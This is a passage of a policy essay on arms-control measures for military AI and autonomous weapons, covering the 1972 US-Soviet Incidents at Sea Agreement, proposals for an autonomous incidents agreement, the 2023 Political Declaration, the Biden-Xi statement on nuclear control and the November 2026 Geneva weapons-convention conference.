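American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea in the 1960s. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments promised that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, or shine searchlights at each other's bridges. They also agreed to signal their manoeuvres and give advance notice of dangerous activities. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit what ships either country could build, which made it easier to accept.

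American officials credited the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters, although better relations in the 1970s probably helped too. The agreement could not prevent deliberate acts, such as in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute about the right to sail there.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would create a forum where governments share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could build on existing maritime talks between the United States and China. In a 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas.

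A rule about distance could slow an exchange, whereas information sharing would not. If both sides had to keep their drones at least 5 km apart, two drones flying toward each other from that distance at 30 m/s each would take 83 seconds to collide. An operator could turn one of them round in that time, provided the radio link works.

Software might follow such a rule more reliably than a warship's captain would. It is harder to get governments to reveal which of their craft are autonomous and how those craft behave, since an opponent could use that knowledge against them. Talks alone guarantee little, as the United States and China had signed a maritime consultation agreement three years before the collision near Hainan.

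### Declarations on military AI and nuclear weapons

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and by Horowitz's count, sixty countries have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, but its supporters agree to test their systems, train people to avoid automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These measures are useful, but the declaration sets no standard for how quickly they must be able to switch a system off. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it does not cover both sides in the confrontations that worry American planners most.

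In February 2026 the United States also declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, as did China. Thirty-five of the 85 participating countries signed.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. Their statement commits both governments to leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person, even if fast weapons have already sunk ships or destroyed radars. It does not define control, include any way to check compliance, or limit the use of AI in systems that warn leaders of an attack. It also does nothing to slow a conventional exchange.

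### Geneva, November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covered these weapons.

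The members instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is finished. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft grew weaker. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

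The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. There was some progress, because the experts now have to draft the instrument itself. Their previous task was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and their chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that they adopted their final report on 4 September. But they must still work by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block binding rules in 2028 as they did in 2026.

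A treaty's effect on escalation would depend on its terms. Campaigners particularly want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but such a ban would not prevent a clash between two automated air-defence networks. Limits on the weapons' operating area, operating time and number of attacks would do more to contain a flash war.

Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate treaties. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them could still restrain many other armed forces, but it could not give those three the mutual means of halting escalation that they would need in a clash with one another.
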